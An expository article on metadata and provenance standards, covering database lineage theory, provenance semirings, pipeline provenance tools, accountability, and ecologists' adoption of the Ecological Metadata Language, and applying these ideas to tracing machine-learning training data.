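# Metadata and provenance standards in databases and scientific infrastructure, and what they offer machine learning accountability

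## Metadata, provenance and accountability: the basic ideas

Metadata is information that describes data, such as its author, units, format, method of collection or licence. Provenance is the record of where data came from, what people and programs did to it, and who was responsible. Since about 1990, database researchers and the people who build shared computing for science have developed ways to keep such records. In machine learning, software forms a model from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Developers now face the same record-keeping task for this data, which may include billions of web pages, most of them by people who have never dealt with the developer. Authors, auditors and governments have begun to ask which pages were used and what was done to them before training.

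### Which metadata is provenance

The date on a newspaper article is metadata. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan observe in *Provenance in Databases* (2009) that people once trusted databases because known and competent staff looked after them, and that nobody does this for the web as a whole. They mention an undated article about United Airlines' near-bankruptcy that Google News promoted in September 2008. Readers could not easily tell whether the news was old.

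Not all metadata is provenance. *Provenance XG Final Report* (Gil, Cheney and colleagues, 2010), written for the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, uses a computer file to explain the difference. The file's creation date is provenance because it relates to how the file came to exist, but its size is only metadata. Under the report's test, a descriptive fact counts as provenance only when someone also states how it relates to the thing's creation.

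The same report describes a fictional news site, BlogAgg, which finds a picture of a sweating panda on a protest page and wants to reprint it. The site's owner needs to know whether anyone altered the picture, who did so, and whether the displayed licence is correct and still in force. The answers are part of the picture's provenance, and details such as its width in pixels do not help with them.

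Gil and colleagues also separate provenance from trust. Trust is a judgement that a reader forms partly from provenance, and readers with different purposes may judge the same record differently. The record also has its own history, since somebody made each statement in it, and that person may have been wrong.

### Lineage, granularity and capture

Lineage is the part of provenance that links an output to the inputs it came from. Cheney and colleagues illustrate it with a travel portal's database, in which one table lists two agencies with their telephone numbers and another lists six tours. One result of a query for agencies that run boat tours is "HarborCruz, 831-3000". The lineage of that result consists of the agency's row in the first table and the row for its $200 boat tour to Monterey in the second. The provenance of those rows also includes who entered them and when, but this lineage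 does not.

Granularity is the size of the unit whose history the record follows. If the unit is a whole table, the HarborCruz line depends on both tables, eight rows in all. If the unit is a row, it depends on two. If the unit is a single value, the query took the name "HarborCruz" from one cell. (Database researchers have separate notions, why-, where- and how-provenance, for the rows that justify a result, the cell that supplied a value and the way the inputs combined.)

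Records of scientific workflows, which are chains of programs that pass data along, have tended to be coarse. Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues (2012), in *Putting Lipstick on Pig*, note that such records typically treat each program as a black box, so every output appears to depend on every input when it may depend on only a few. Herschel, Diestelkämper and Ben Lahmar (2017), in *A survey on provenance*, point out that tracing individual data items typically requires structured data and operations with a precise, known meaning. Database queries usually meet these requirements, but programs whose workings nobody has described do not.

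Capture means making the record, either by software as it runs or by hand. For automatic capture, Wang and Madnick (1990), in *A Polygen Model for Heterogeneous Database Systems*, designed a query system that attaches source labels to every value and updates them with each operation. A surveyor who types "traced from a paper map, June 1996" into a form is capturing provenance by hand. Both methods add work, and Herschel and colleagues warn that capture generally puts extra load on a data processing system. They suspect that unclear system requirements are one reason practical applications have not adopted more of the research.

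### Two research traditions

Wang and Madnick's paper is a convenient starting point for the database tradition. Designers of systems that query several databases at once had tried to make all the information seem to come from one place. In field studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wang and Madnick found that users liked this simplicity but also wanted to know the source of each value. Their example is a journalist who asks for the names of chief executives with an MBA from a certain school. The names come from a company database, but the system uses degrees in an alumni database to select them. A full record of the sources has to name both databases, even though nothing from the alumni database appears in the answer. Wang and Madnick surveyed more than forty American commercial systems and knew of none that kept labels recording these sources.

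The other tradition developed among librarians, mapping agencies and research funders, and it depended on people agreeing what to write down. In April 1994, President Clinton ordered US federal agencies to document new geospatial data (data tied to places on the earth) under a common standard from January 1995, as the U.S. Geological Survey's *Standards for the Preparation of Digital Geospatial Metadata* (1997) recounts. The standard was mainly for finding data and judging its fitness for use, but it also covered provenance. Its *Data Quality Information* chapter has a lineage entry that must contain at least one processing step, with a description and a date. However, agencies do not have to name a contact responsible for the step, and "Unknown" is a valid date, so an agency could comply in full and still give a later reader very little information.

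Dublin Core, a much shorter scheme, came out of a workshop in Dublin, Ohio, in March 1995. *The Essential Elements of Network Object Description* (Weibel, 1995) reports that fifty-two librarians, archivists, scholars and standards makers settled on thirteen optional elements for describing documents on the internet, including title, author, subject and date. One guiding principle was that the elements should concern properties a cataloguer can discover by examining the work itself. A title can usually be found this way, but a work's history is harder to recover because a copy often carries no sign of the original. The thirteen did include "Source", for the object from which the described one derives. The scheme later grew to fifteen elements and became an international standard, ISO 15836, in 2003, according to *Dublin Core*, a page by DCMI, the initiative that maintains the scheme.

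In January 2003, an expert panel advising the US National Science Foundation addressed the wider question of who should pay for and run scientific infrastructure. Its report, *Revolutionizing Science and Engineering Through Cyberinfrastructure* (Atkins, Droegemeier and colleagues, 2003), usually called the Atkins report after the panel's chair, compared researchers' shared computing to the roads and power grids of an industrial economy. The report used the term "cyberinfrastructure" to include institutions and staff as well as machines and software. Britain had a comparable programme called e-science, the usual European term.

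The panel heard 62 presentations and received 700 survey responses. Researchers told it repeatedly that they needed lasting organisations to look after data, staffed by people trained in both a science and knowledge management who would keep improving the metadata. In the Atkins report, the panel wrote that much of the data scientists were looking for ended up in "data mortuaries" rather than archives. It also repeated a remark from a meeting of environmental researchers that some scientists spent up to 75% of their time finding and converting data from other fields. That figure is anecdotal, though later researchers studied this kind of effort closely under the name "metadata friction". In line with these concerns, the panel assigned $660 million of roughly $1 billion a year in new money to running computing centres, data repositories, digital libraries and user support, and $60 million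 to fundamental research on cyberinfrastructure. It added that the foundation had arguably under-supported permanent staff in order to fund more grants.

A database system can record lineage automatically, but only for data inside the database. Metadata standards can cover almost anything if someone enters the information. Training data for machine learning passes through many separate programs and is partly handled by people, so developers need to draw on both approaches.

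### One web page in a training pipeline

A data pipeline is the sequence of steps that prepares data before a model trains on it. The following example is invented and much simpler than a real pipeline. A retired gardener's website has a page on how to prune an old apple tree. A company is collecting web pages to train a model that writes text.

1. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies the gardener's page on 3 March together with its address. It also copies a page on another site, whose owner reprinted the gardener's text without asking.
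2. A filter discards pages that are too short, in the wrong language or poorly written. To judge the writing it uses a scoring program, which the company built from encyclopedia articles as models of good prose. Both copies of the pruning text pass.
3. A deduplication program looks for nearly identical texts and keeps one from each group. It happens to keep the reprint and discard the gardener's own page.
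4. A contract worker labels the surviving copy "gardening, instructions".
5. The company trains its model on the labelled pages.

In September the gardener writes to the company and asks it to withdraw the page.

An employee who searches the dataset for the gardener's address finds nothing, and may reply in good faith that the page is not there, even though its text is there under another address. To find the text, the employee needs a record from step 3 that links the discarded page to the one that replaced it. This is page-level lineage, and the company has to record it while the deduplication program runs, because the discarded copy may not exist afterwards. A record for the whole dataset ("web pages, collected in March") would be accurate but would not help the gardener.

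Step 2 has the same problem as the alumni database. The encyclopedia articles may never enter the training data, but they affected what did, and nobody could tell this from the finished dataset. The step also shows that other metadata can become provenance. A page's length, like a file's size, is ordinarily just description. But once the record shows that the filter kept the page because it exceeded a minimum length, the length helps explain why the page is there, which makes it provenance by the test of Gil and colleagues.

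Deleting the reprint from the dataset would not change the model the company has already trained. Determining whether the pruning text affected a given answer from that model is a separate and harder problem. The chain can also continue past the model. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a "decision–action lineage" that runs from source data through a system's inferences to the decisions and actions that follow. They present the term as their own working vocabulary, not an established one.

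Four people might consult the company's record, and they would not want the same things from it.

| Who asks | The question | What the record needs to contain |
|---|---|---|
| The company's engineer | Why is the pruning advice bad, and can we rebuild the March dataset to find out? | Versions and settings of each program, and the order of the steps |
| The gardener, as contributor | Is my text in there under any address? | The source of every copy, including the discarded ones |
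| An outside auditor | Did the company do what its documentation describes? | Dated logs that someone else can check against the data |
| The regulator | Did the company have the right to use the page, and what did it do about the request? | Licence or other legal ground, date of the request, action taken, person responsible |

*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013), an introduction to the W3C's provenance standard, lists general uses of provenance that cover these questions: reproducing a result, settling ownership and rights, deciding whether to trust information, and verifying that a process met its requirements. The needs behind these questions also conflict. Logs that satisfy the auditor may disclose trade secrets, so one scenario in the 2010 W3C report calls for proof that still works when a company releases only part of it. The gardener wants the page gone, but if the company erases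 every trace of it, nobody can later confirm the withdrawal or stop the next crawl from collecting the page again. The company could instead keep a short code computed from the text, but that code would miss a reprint with a few words changed.

### Accountability and transparency

Even if the company keeps a record good enough for all four, it may be accountable to none of them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, so applying the definition to a company that trains models extends it, but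 nothing in it requires the actor to be a government.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it an actor merely provides information and is free to stop. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries can obtain redress but cannot punish anyone. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act.

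Transparency differs from accountability. A company is transparent when outsiders can see what it does, even if no particular forum scrutinizes it. Bovens treats open government as an important precondition of accountability, since forums need information, but not as a form of it. Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, gives accountability three components: establishing facts and who was responsible for them, applying standards to the conduct, and being able to sanction it. Provenance helps establish facts and responsibility. A record can show that the deduplication program discarded the gardener's page on a certain day and that a certain team ran it. Judging whether the company should have asked permission requires a standard from outside the record, and imposing a penalty requires somebody with the power to do so.

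So a record can exist without anyone being able to read it or act on it. The company might publish its entire log as a file of several billion lines. The gardener could not search it. A university researcher could search it and find the reprint, but would have no right to an answer from the company. A regulator might have that right but no staff who understand the log. Conversely, a company that opens its records in confidence to a regulator that can question and fine it is accountable in Bovens's sense, even though the public sees nothing.

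## Database lineage: tracing a query result to its source records

To answer the gardener, the company must trace one surviving text back to the pages behind it. Database researchers worked on a simpler version of this problem, in which software traces a query's result to the source records it depends on. Between 1990 and 2007, they defined "depends on" more and more precisely, and others have since applied parts of that work to the preparation of training data.

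### Which records contributed

Wang and Madnick's system, Polygen, stores three things in each cell of a table: the value, the databases it came from, and the databases that helped to select it. When a query compares two columns, Polygen adds the databases behind both columns to the third item in every cell of the row. Each name in the journalist's list of chief executives is therefore stored with the company database as its source, and with both the company and alumni databases as the ones that helped to select it. If a query asks for the rows of one table that are missing from another, Polygen adds every source of the second table to the third item, because it has to compare each row with the whole second table.

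These labels name whole databases. A journalist who doubts one name on the list can see that the alumni database was used to produce it, but not which alumni record to look up.

In 2000 Cui and Widom, in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, traced results to individual records. A data warehouse collects data from several other systems and stores the results of standard queries on it. Given one item in such a stored result, their algorithm finds the set of source items that produced it. Cheney and colleagues restate the definition for a single operation. The lineage of an output row is the largest set of source rows that meets two conditions:

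1. The operation, run on that set alone, produces exactly that output row.
2. Every row in the set contributes. If it stands alone in place of the other rows from its table, the operation still produces something.

For a table of total sales by region, the lineage of the northern total is every sales record from the northern region. When a query has several operations, the tracing algorithm works backwards through them one at a time.

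### Alternatives and copies

Lineage puts all the contributing rows into one set, which doesn't show whether the result needs every one of them. In the travel portal's database, the query for agencies with boat tours also returns BayTours, which runs one boat tour to Santa Cruz and another to Monterey. The lineage of the BayTours line is the agency's row and both tour rows. Either tour is enough to keep BayTours in the result, but someone reading the lineage might conclude that cancelling the Santa Cruz trip would remove it.

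*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) keeps alternative derivations of a result separate. Its why-provenance for BayTours has two sets, one containing the agency's row and the Santa Cruz tour, and the other containing the agency's row and the Monterey tour. Each set is a "witness", meaning its records are enough to produce the result. A full list of witnesses could be exponentially long, because adding any irrelevant record to a witness makes another witness. The definition therefore includes only a smaller family of witnesses, which software can calculate efficiently from the query and the data. Every other witness contains a member of that family.

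Their second notion, where-provenance, identifies the cells from which the query copied a value. BayTours' telephone number comes from the agency's row. The query copies nothing from the tour rows, although it would not return this answer without a tour. Where-provenance is useful for correcting a wrong telephone number, while why-provenance explains why BayTours is on the list. Polygen had already made a similar distinction between a value's origin and the databases that helped to select it, but only for whole databases.

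### Recording now or reconstructing later

There are two ways to compute any of these. The eager approach, as in Polygen, changes the query so that it carries labels along with the data. This slows the query and takes up storage, but the provenance remains available even if the sources disappear. The lazy approach records nothing extra while the query runs, and works out the provenance from the sources, the output and the query when someone asks about a result. According to Cheney and colleagues, lazy methods suit systems that nobody can modify or that are short of storage, but they fail once the source data is gone.

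A system can combine the lazy approach, which traces lineage on request, with stored data. Cui and Widom traced lineage this way but also proposed storing some auxiliary tables in the warehouse, which made tracing across several sources faster and kept the answers consistent. A company that trains on web pages can use the lazy approach only if it keeps the pages as they were when it collected them and the exact code that processed them.

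### Provenance as arithmetic

Witnesses show which combinations of records are sufficient for a result, but not how many times the query derives it or how often it uses each record. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced a form of provenance that keeps this information. Several database calculations, including counting duplicates, handling uncertain data and tracing lineage, combine row labels in similar ways, so the paper replaces their specific operations with a general addition and multiplication.

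Each source record is labeled with its own symbol. A projection keeps only some columns, which can make rows identical. When a projection or a union merges identical rows, the system adds their labels, because any one of the rows would have been enough to produce the result. When a join combines two matching rows, the system multiplies their labels, because the result needs both. These labels form a commutative semiring, meaning that they have a zero, a one, and an addition and multiplication that follow the usual laws of arithmetic, but they need not allow subtraction or division. Green and colleagues proved that labels must have this structure for standard rearrangements of a query, such as reordering its joins, to leave the labels unchanged.

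Their example has one table with three records, tagged p, r and s.

| Tag | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | b | c |
| r | d | b | e |
| s | f | g | e |

The query returns pairs of an A value and a C value, which it finds in two ways. The first takes the A value from one record and the C value from a record with the same B value. The second takes both values from one record and requires a record with the same C value. In both, a record can match itself.

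For the result (d, e), only r contains d, and its B value is b. Among the records with that B value, only r has e in column C, so the first method matches r with itself and gives r × r, or r². In the second method, r supplies both d and e, and two records, r and s, have e in column C. That gives r² + rs. The union adds the two expressions, for a total of 2r² + rs.

For (f, e), only s contains f, and no other record shares its B value, so the first method gives s². The second matches s with itself and with r, giving s² + rs. The total is 2s² + rs. The same procedure gives the other three results.

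| Result | Contributing records | Polynomial | Copies if p=2, r=5, s=1 | If r=0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | {p} | 2p² | 8 | stays |
| (a, e) | {p, r} | pr | 10 | disappears |
| (d, c) | {p, r} | pr | 10 | disappears |
| (d, e) | {r, s} | 2r² + rs | 55 | disappears |
| (f, e) | {r, s} | 2s² + rs | 7 | stays |

The last two results have the same contributing records, but deleting r affects them differently. Setting r to 0 turns 2r² + rs into 0, so (d, e) disappears, and turns 2s² + rs into 2s², so (f, e) stays. Working out these effects is called deletion propagation, and with the polynomials it doesn't require rerunning the query.

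The fourth column gives the number of copies of each result that the query would return if the table allowed duplicates and held two copies of p's record, five of r's and one of s's. That number is 2 × 5² + 5 × 1 = 55 for (d, e) and 2 × 1² + 5 × 1 = 7 for (f, e).

Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" for the flat set {r, s}, which the 2009 survey by Cheney and colleagues calls lineage. Buneman, Khanna and Tan's witnesses would distinguish the two results, because (d, e) has the witnesses {r} and {r, s}, while (f, e) has {s} and {r, s}. They would also give the correct result for the deletion. But they omit the factor of 2 and the squares, so nobody could calculate 55 or 7 from them. Green and colleagues suggested the name how-provenance for the polynomials, and it is still used.

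### One polynomial for many questions

The paper's central theorem is that replacing the symbols with values after running a query gives the same answer as putting those values on the source records first and then running it. The system can therefore run the query once with a symbol on each record, keep the polynomials, and evaluate them later using whatever addition and multiplication suit the values. It does not need to know in advance what people will ask about the result.

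The multiplicities above use ordinary numbers. Deletion instead uses two values, present and absent, with addition meaning "or" and multiplication meaning "and". The same substitution handles a simple form of trust. If the records a reader distrusts are marked absent, the results that remain can be derived from trusted records alone. The data-sharing system ORCHESTRA used how-provenance to let participants filter each other's updates by trust.

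Calculating a result's probability requires substituting events for the polynomial's variables, with addition meaning "either happens" and multiplication meaning "both happen". In the paper's example, the three records are correct independently of each other, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The polynomial for (d, e), 2r² + rs, reduces to the event that r is correct, so (d, e) has a probability of 0.5. The probability for (f, e) is 0.1. Substituting the probabilities r = 0.5 and s = 0.1 directly into 2r² + rs gives 0.55, which is wrong because it counts overlapping possibilities more than once.

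*Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases* (Senellart, 2017) applies the idea to security clearance at a fictitious intelligence agency. A query asks which cities have at least two employees. Paris has three, with records marked confidential, top secret and restricted. Multiplication now takes the higher of two clearance levels, because a reader has to see both records, and addition takes the lower, because any one pair of employees is enough. The result for Paris is "confidential", so a reader with that clearance can learn that the agency has at least two employees there without having access to the top secret record.

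### Where the algebra runs into trouble

Two queries that return the same rows on every database can still give those rows different provenance. Cheney and colleagues show this with a table containing the rows (1, 2), (1, 3) and (4, 2). One query copies the table. The other returns each row if some row has the same first value, which is always true because every row matches itself. If t and u are the tags of the first two rows, the first query gives (1, 2) the polynomial t and the second gives it t² + tu.

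How much this matters depends on the question. Both polynomials predict that (1, 2) disappears if t does and survives the loss of u. In general, as Senellart notes, two queries are logically equivalent exactly when they agree on presence and absence in this way. But with one copy of each row, the first polynomial gives a count of 1 and the second gives 2. Where-provenance also depends on how the query is written. In the boat tour query, the programmer can take the agency's name from either the agencies table or the tours table, which changes the recorded source of "HarborCruz" but not the answer. DBNotes, a system that carries users' notes along with data, can avoid this by collecting the notes that any equivalent version of the query would have attached. An auditor who compares two companies' logs should therefore expect some differences that come only from how programmers wrote their code.

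The basic algebra also covers only positive queries, where adding source records can never remove a result. "Cities with exactly one employee" is not positive, because adding a second employee in a city removes that city from the result. Green and colleagues left such queries for later work. Lineage and Polygen had already handled them crudely, by making a result depend on the entire table that the query subtracted.

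Later researchers tried two more exact methods. One adds a form of subtraction that stops at zero, so that 2 minus 5 is 0. It works for many kinds of label, but Senellart (2024) reports in *On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory* that it breaks some familiar laws of arithmetic and that a single polynomial no longer serves every purpose. The other method gives each record a second symbol for its absence, so provenance can also describe a result that did not occur. For example, the agency has two employees in New York, so the "exactly one" query does not return the city, but it would if exactly one of the two records were missing.

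Totals and averages need different treatment because deleting a record may change a value without removing the row. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen attach provenance to the value itself. A count of the agency's cities becomes a sum with one term for each city, and the New York term disappears only if the records of both New York employees are deleted. The method covers sums, counts, minimums and maximums, which don't depend on the order of the records.

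Much of this now runs in ProvSQL, an extension to the PostgreSQL database. Storing expanded polynomials could take exponential space, so ProvSQL stores them as a network of additions and multiplications in which results share common parts. The developers first kept the network in an ordinary database table, which Senellart calls extremely inefficient because every query triggered many updates. They then tried shared memory, but it was too small and lost its contents on restart, so they settled on files on disk. ProvSQL uses the truncated subtraction despite its flaws. As of 2024, it supported totals and counts only as the last step of a query, and it could not handle recursive queries, which repeatedly use their own results.

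### Filters, joins and missing values in training data

Some steps in preparing training data are already database operations. Filtering selects rows, and removing exact duplicates works like a projection. If the gardener's page has the tag g, the reprint has the tag h and their texts are identical, the surviving text has the provenance g + h. Setting g to 0 leaves h, so the company can see that withdrawing the gardener's page will not remove the text and that it also has to deal with the reprint. The algebra does not cover a program that looks for nearly identical texts, because such a program does not match by equality. The company still needs a log from the program itself.

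Data scientists mostly prepare tables with Python code instead of database queries. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-Grained Provenance* (Chapman, Lauro and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that records the history of individual table cells as such code runs. The user adds two lines to a script. The tool then compares the table before and after each step, infers from the changes what kind of step it was, and fills in a matching template in the W3C's PROV standard format.

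- **Filters.** The tool records every deleted cell and the step that deleted it. It writes nothing for cells that pass through unchanged.
- **Joins.** It links each output value to the cell that supplied it, and also records the cells that the join compared to find a match. Searching the input tables for each output row took 0.07 seconds per row in early tests, so the tool matches short codes computed from the rows instead.
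- **Imputation.** This means filling in missing values, for instance by giving a customer with no postcode the most common postcode in the table. The tool can see that the gap has gone but not how the program chose the value, so it links each value in the column to all the values that were there before.

Comparing tables cannot reveal every value used in an imputation. If the program had used a customer's age to guess the postcode, the record would not show that dependence. Rescaling a column to run from 0 to 1 has a similar problem. Every new value depends on the column's lowest and highest values, but the tool links it only to the old value in the same cell. The record therefore omits the two extremes, which have the same role as the alumni database in the journalist's query.

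Recording provenance for every cell takes a lot of storage. Chapman and colleagues ran three standard pipelines on a laptop, which predict credit risk, reoffending and income. Capture took at most 28 seconds, but the income data, with 32,561 rows, produced 1.04 GB of provenance. Most of that came from one step that replaced columns of categories with 90 yes-or-no columns, creating about 2.9 million new cells to document. In a separate test, joining two tables, each with more than a million rows, produced 3.04 GB of provenance, over twice the size of the tables.

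*In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) presents TensProv, a system that avoids storing a separate record for each cell by recording where rows came from and working out the cells when someone asks. It describes a join as a three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones. A 1 at position (4, 7, 2) means that output row 4 combines row 7 of the first table with row 2 of the second. Almost all the entries are 0, so the system stores only the positions of the ones. A short string of bits records which columns a step kept, so 10011 means that it kept the first, fourth and fifth of five. The system combines the row and column information to trace a single cell.

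| Pipeline | Input rows | Chapman and colleagues: capture time | Chapman and colleagues: storage | Same tool, memory measured by Belhajjame and colleagues | TensProv: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 1.8 s | 20 MB | 187 MB | 0.36 MB |
| Reoffending | 7,214 | 1.4 s | 71 MB | 219 MB | 3.52 MB |
| Income | 32,561 | 28 s | 1.04 GB | 4,012 MB | 10.44 MB |

TensProv captured provenance in under two seconds for each pipeline. Its record for the large join was 6.5 MB according to the paper's results table but about 29 MB according to its text, compared with 3.04 GB for the earlier tool. If storage per row stayed the same, a join of a billion rows would need roughly 6 to 25 GB, which is small compared with the size of a billion web pages. However, the largest tables tested had about 2.6 million rows.

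TensProv achieves part of this saving by linking an imputed row only to the same row before imputation, even though the new value depends on the whole column. It keeps a copy of the table from before any such step so that it can recompute the value later. It holds its records in memory because Belhajjame and colleagues designed it for developers who are still working on a pipeline. A company that expects questions months afterwards would need to save those records. Multiplying the grids for successive steps produces a single table that links the final rows to the original ones. Belhajjame and colleagues suggest using TensProv to check that every row of a finished dataset comes from someone who gave consent.

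Row-level records can also reveal mistakes in data preparation. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (2024) describes mlinspect, a Python library that translates data preparation code into something like a database query plan. It then passes row labels from step to step, even when the steps use different software libraries, adding a constant amount of computation per row. These labels let a developer check, for example, whether a filter has removed a larger share of women than men, even after an earlier step has dropped the gender column. The tool depends on the details of Python libraries, which change. Belhajjame and colleagues could not get it to run on Python 3.13.2.

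Lazy tracing can add even less overhead while a pipeline runs. *Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (2024) presents PredTrace, which turns a question about an output row into search conditions on the source tables. It added nothing to the running time of 65 of 70 data science pipelines. In the other five, it had to save one intermediate table, which took less than a second. Most questions about pipelines with small inputs took under 0.1 seconds to answer. This may be the option with the least overhead for a company that keeps its source data.

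These tools have more trouble with the program that scores pages for good prose, because it is neither a filter on a stored value nor a join. Chapman and colleagues' tool could show which rows such a program changed, but it would have to assume that each change depended on all the inputs. The tool's record also ends with the finished training set, because training blends the examples into shared numerical parameters, and the rules for filters and joins don't describe that blending.

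## Ecological Metadata Language: how 26 research sites adopted one standard

Provenance tools such as TensProv can trace a number through a filter or a join, but they cannot show what the number measured, so someone who knows has to record it. In the 2000s, a network of American ecologists tried to get 26 research sites to do this in a common format, the Ecological Metadata Language (EML). Sociologists observed the effort, and several of the staff who did the work published their own accounts.

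The Long Term Ecological Research network (LTER) began in 1980 with six sites and grew to 26, including deserts, lakes, Arctic tundra and cities. It aims to follow ecological change over decades, longer than any grant and often longer than a career. Each site runs its own databases and has at least one information manager to maintain them. The sites' ways of organizing data differed considerably. In *Metadata Standards*, Millerand and Bowker (2009) mention that researchers measuring chlorophyll in seawater made a separate file for each trip, while those working on a lake put a whole year's measurements in one file. In 1996 the network began planning a system that would let people search all the local databases together.

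EML originated outside the LTER network. A researcher at the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis in Santa Barbara wrote version 1.0 with two doctoral students in 1997, using descriptors that a committee of the Ecological Society of America had recommended. The center tested the early versions on its own data, ran into difficulties, won a second grant to rewrite the language and invited volunteers to help. In 2001 the team showed a beta of version 2.0 to LTER's information managers at their annual meeting, and the managers agreed by consensus to adopt it. The finished version came out in December 2002, according to the Metadata Standards Catalog's *EML (Ecological Metadata Language)*.

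The network's governing body formally approved EML in 2003, as San Gil, Baker and colleagues (2009) recount in *The Long-Term Ecological Research community metadata standardisation project*. After 2005 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds the sites, included EML in its site reviews. By the summer of 2007 all 26 sites had standardised at least some of their metadata, and together they had produced about 6,000 records.

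### What a record holds

An EML record is a text file that labels each piece of information with a tag so that people and programs can find it. Jones, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) give a short example in *Ecological Metadata Language (EML)* for a dataset on algae in southeast Alaska. The example record has a title, a creator with an email address, two keywords ("biomass" and "productivity") and a contact, who is also the creator. EML also covers places, dates, species, methods and the layout of the data files, but a record can leave most of these out.

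LTER staff distinguished three levels of detail.

| Level | What the record contains | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Title, owner, contact | Cite the data and write to somebody about it |
| Discovery | Also an abstract, keywords, the area and dates covered, and perhaps a link to a catalogue | Find the data in a search and judge whether it might be relevant |
| Attribute-level, or "rich" | Also the file's location, provenance and layout, and each column's meaning, type and unit | Load the table into a program and combine it with other tables |

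The Environmental Data Initiative's *Introducing the Ecological Metadata Language* explains that a record is "schema-valid" if it breaks none of the format's rules. A minimal record passes this test, so a program can read a valid record, but the record may not describe the data well enough for anyone to use them.

### Two accounts of the same events

Millerand and Bowker studied the network while the sites were still converting their records, and found that people disagreed about whether EML had succeeded. The developers and the network's coordinators considered it a success because one of the most important research communities in their field had adopted the standard, and the sites now only had to implement it.

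Millerand and Bowker describe EML in 2001 as "a metadata standard without data". The information managers thought the work was unfinished. The standard was hard to understand as a whole, and its conversion tools were unusable because they did not fit the sites' existing systems. Some sites had to reorganise all their data management, on top of their normal work and with very little extra money. The managers still wanted a common standard, but they thought this one had to be partly redeveloped before they could use it.

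The adoption rate for EML depended heavily on how it was measured. *Making an Issue out of a Standard* (Millerand, Ribes and colleagues, 2013) reports four of the network's own surveys. In December 2003, seven of 21 sites said they had implemented EML, but only three had at least basic records for all their datasets. The share of sites that had implemented it rose to 90% at the end of 2005 and 100% in 2007, but a site counted as soon as it had converted a single dataset. In 2007, only half the sites offered records detailed enough for software to read and interpret the data.

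In their report's abstract, San Gil and colleagues describe all 6,000 records as rich, but their charts show some of the converted metadata at discovery level or below. Scientists in the network also judged success by whether they could run large studies across many sites through one interface. San Gil and colleagues still called automatic synthesis of this kind "quite a lofty vision".

The sociologists acknowledge that they were not neutral observers. Karen Baker, who co-wrote the 2013 paper with three others, was the information manager for two sites. The team also helped to organise the 2005 workshop at which the managers' separate complaints became a shared account. Their version probably leans towards the managers' view, but the four surveys support what they say about the delay, and the network's coordinating office ran two of those surveys. Baker is also the second author of the network's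 progress report, so the two publications do not come from opposing sides.

### Units, and what "enactment" means

Measurement units caused some of the worst trouble. One information manager received nutrient data in "micromoles", a unit missing from EML's dictionary. She asked the laboratory and learned that the values were in micromoles per litre, a concentration rather than an amount. The scientists at her site had always used the short form among themselves. She then had to check her datasets one at a time, guess what each odd unit meant and ask a scientist to confirm it. A manager elsewhere pointed out that "micromoles per liter" and "micromolar" are equal in size, but the second is correct only for dissolved substances.

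The dictionary was thin because units came up late in a funded project. *Infrastructure Time* (Karasti, Baker and Millerand, 2010) explains that the developers took an existing scheme of physical units and added a category called "custom" for everything else. Most of the units ecologists use, such as the number of eggs in a nest, fell into that category. A program cannot safely combine two columns whose units are both labeled only as "custom".

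In principle, the managers could have raised this earlier, since anyone could join the design work. But *Towards Standardization* (Yarmey and Baker, 2013) calls the process "open in theory but closed in practice". The developers spent hours a day on it and discussed it constantly in online chat, and a volunteer with a full-time job at a field site couldn't keep up.

The managers devised their own workarounds. Two of them made a spreadsheet template that could be converted into EML, and other sites borrowed it. Several exchanged lists of units to compare their translations, and in 2005 they demonstrated a shared dictionary built from the lists of six sites. This grew into a registry with two levels of acceptance. A site can immediately enter a new unit with the status "site" and continue its records while the group decides whether the whole network should accept the unit.

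Millerand and Bowker call this kind of work "enactment", a term they take from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. Local staff who enact a standard interpret it, change their own procedures to suit it and get parts of it changed to suit them, whereas installing software means putting a finished product in place. On this view, EML existed at a site only to the extent that people there made it work.

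Putting EML into practice also moved work from researchers to information managers. The developers had expected researchers to describe their own data, and had not explicitly mentioned information managers in their plans for using EML. Many researchers declined because describing data in EML could double the work of entering it, and they had neither the time nor the interest to learn the language. The managers did it for them and gained some recognition in return. From 2004 the standard's documentation credited them as developers, and a new committee gave them as many seats as the scientists, but most scientists in the network still regarded them as support staff.

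San Gil and colleagues call the requirement to adopt EML an unfunded mandate, because the network imposed it without paying for it. The network office did hire one person in 2005 to coordinate the conversion and help the sites. The managers wrote a guide to good practice, first released in 2004. Funding reviews later required each site to show that it followed current best practices, although Millerand and colleagues found that the managers had received no additional resources for their work on behalf of the network.

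### Metadata friction, and metadata as conversation

Researchers in other fields were reluctant too. In *Science friction*, Edwards, Mayernik and colleagues (2011) use "metadata friction" for the time, energy and attention that people spend creating, handling and managing metadata. Climate modellers told them that the questionnaire for one simulation in a large international comparison could take up to two full days to fill in, and the comparison included hundreds of simulations. A scientist who fills in such a form gets little or nothing for it, and the work mostly helps strangers who may never use the data.

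Edwards and colleagues argue that metadata is both a product and a process, and that the product seldom works without the process. The product is a finished description, like an entry in a library catalogue, which they say is what people usually think of as metadata. The process is the emails, phone calls and corrections through which scientists work out what somebody else's data means.

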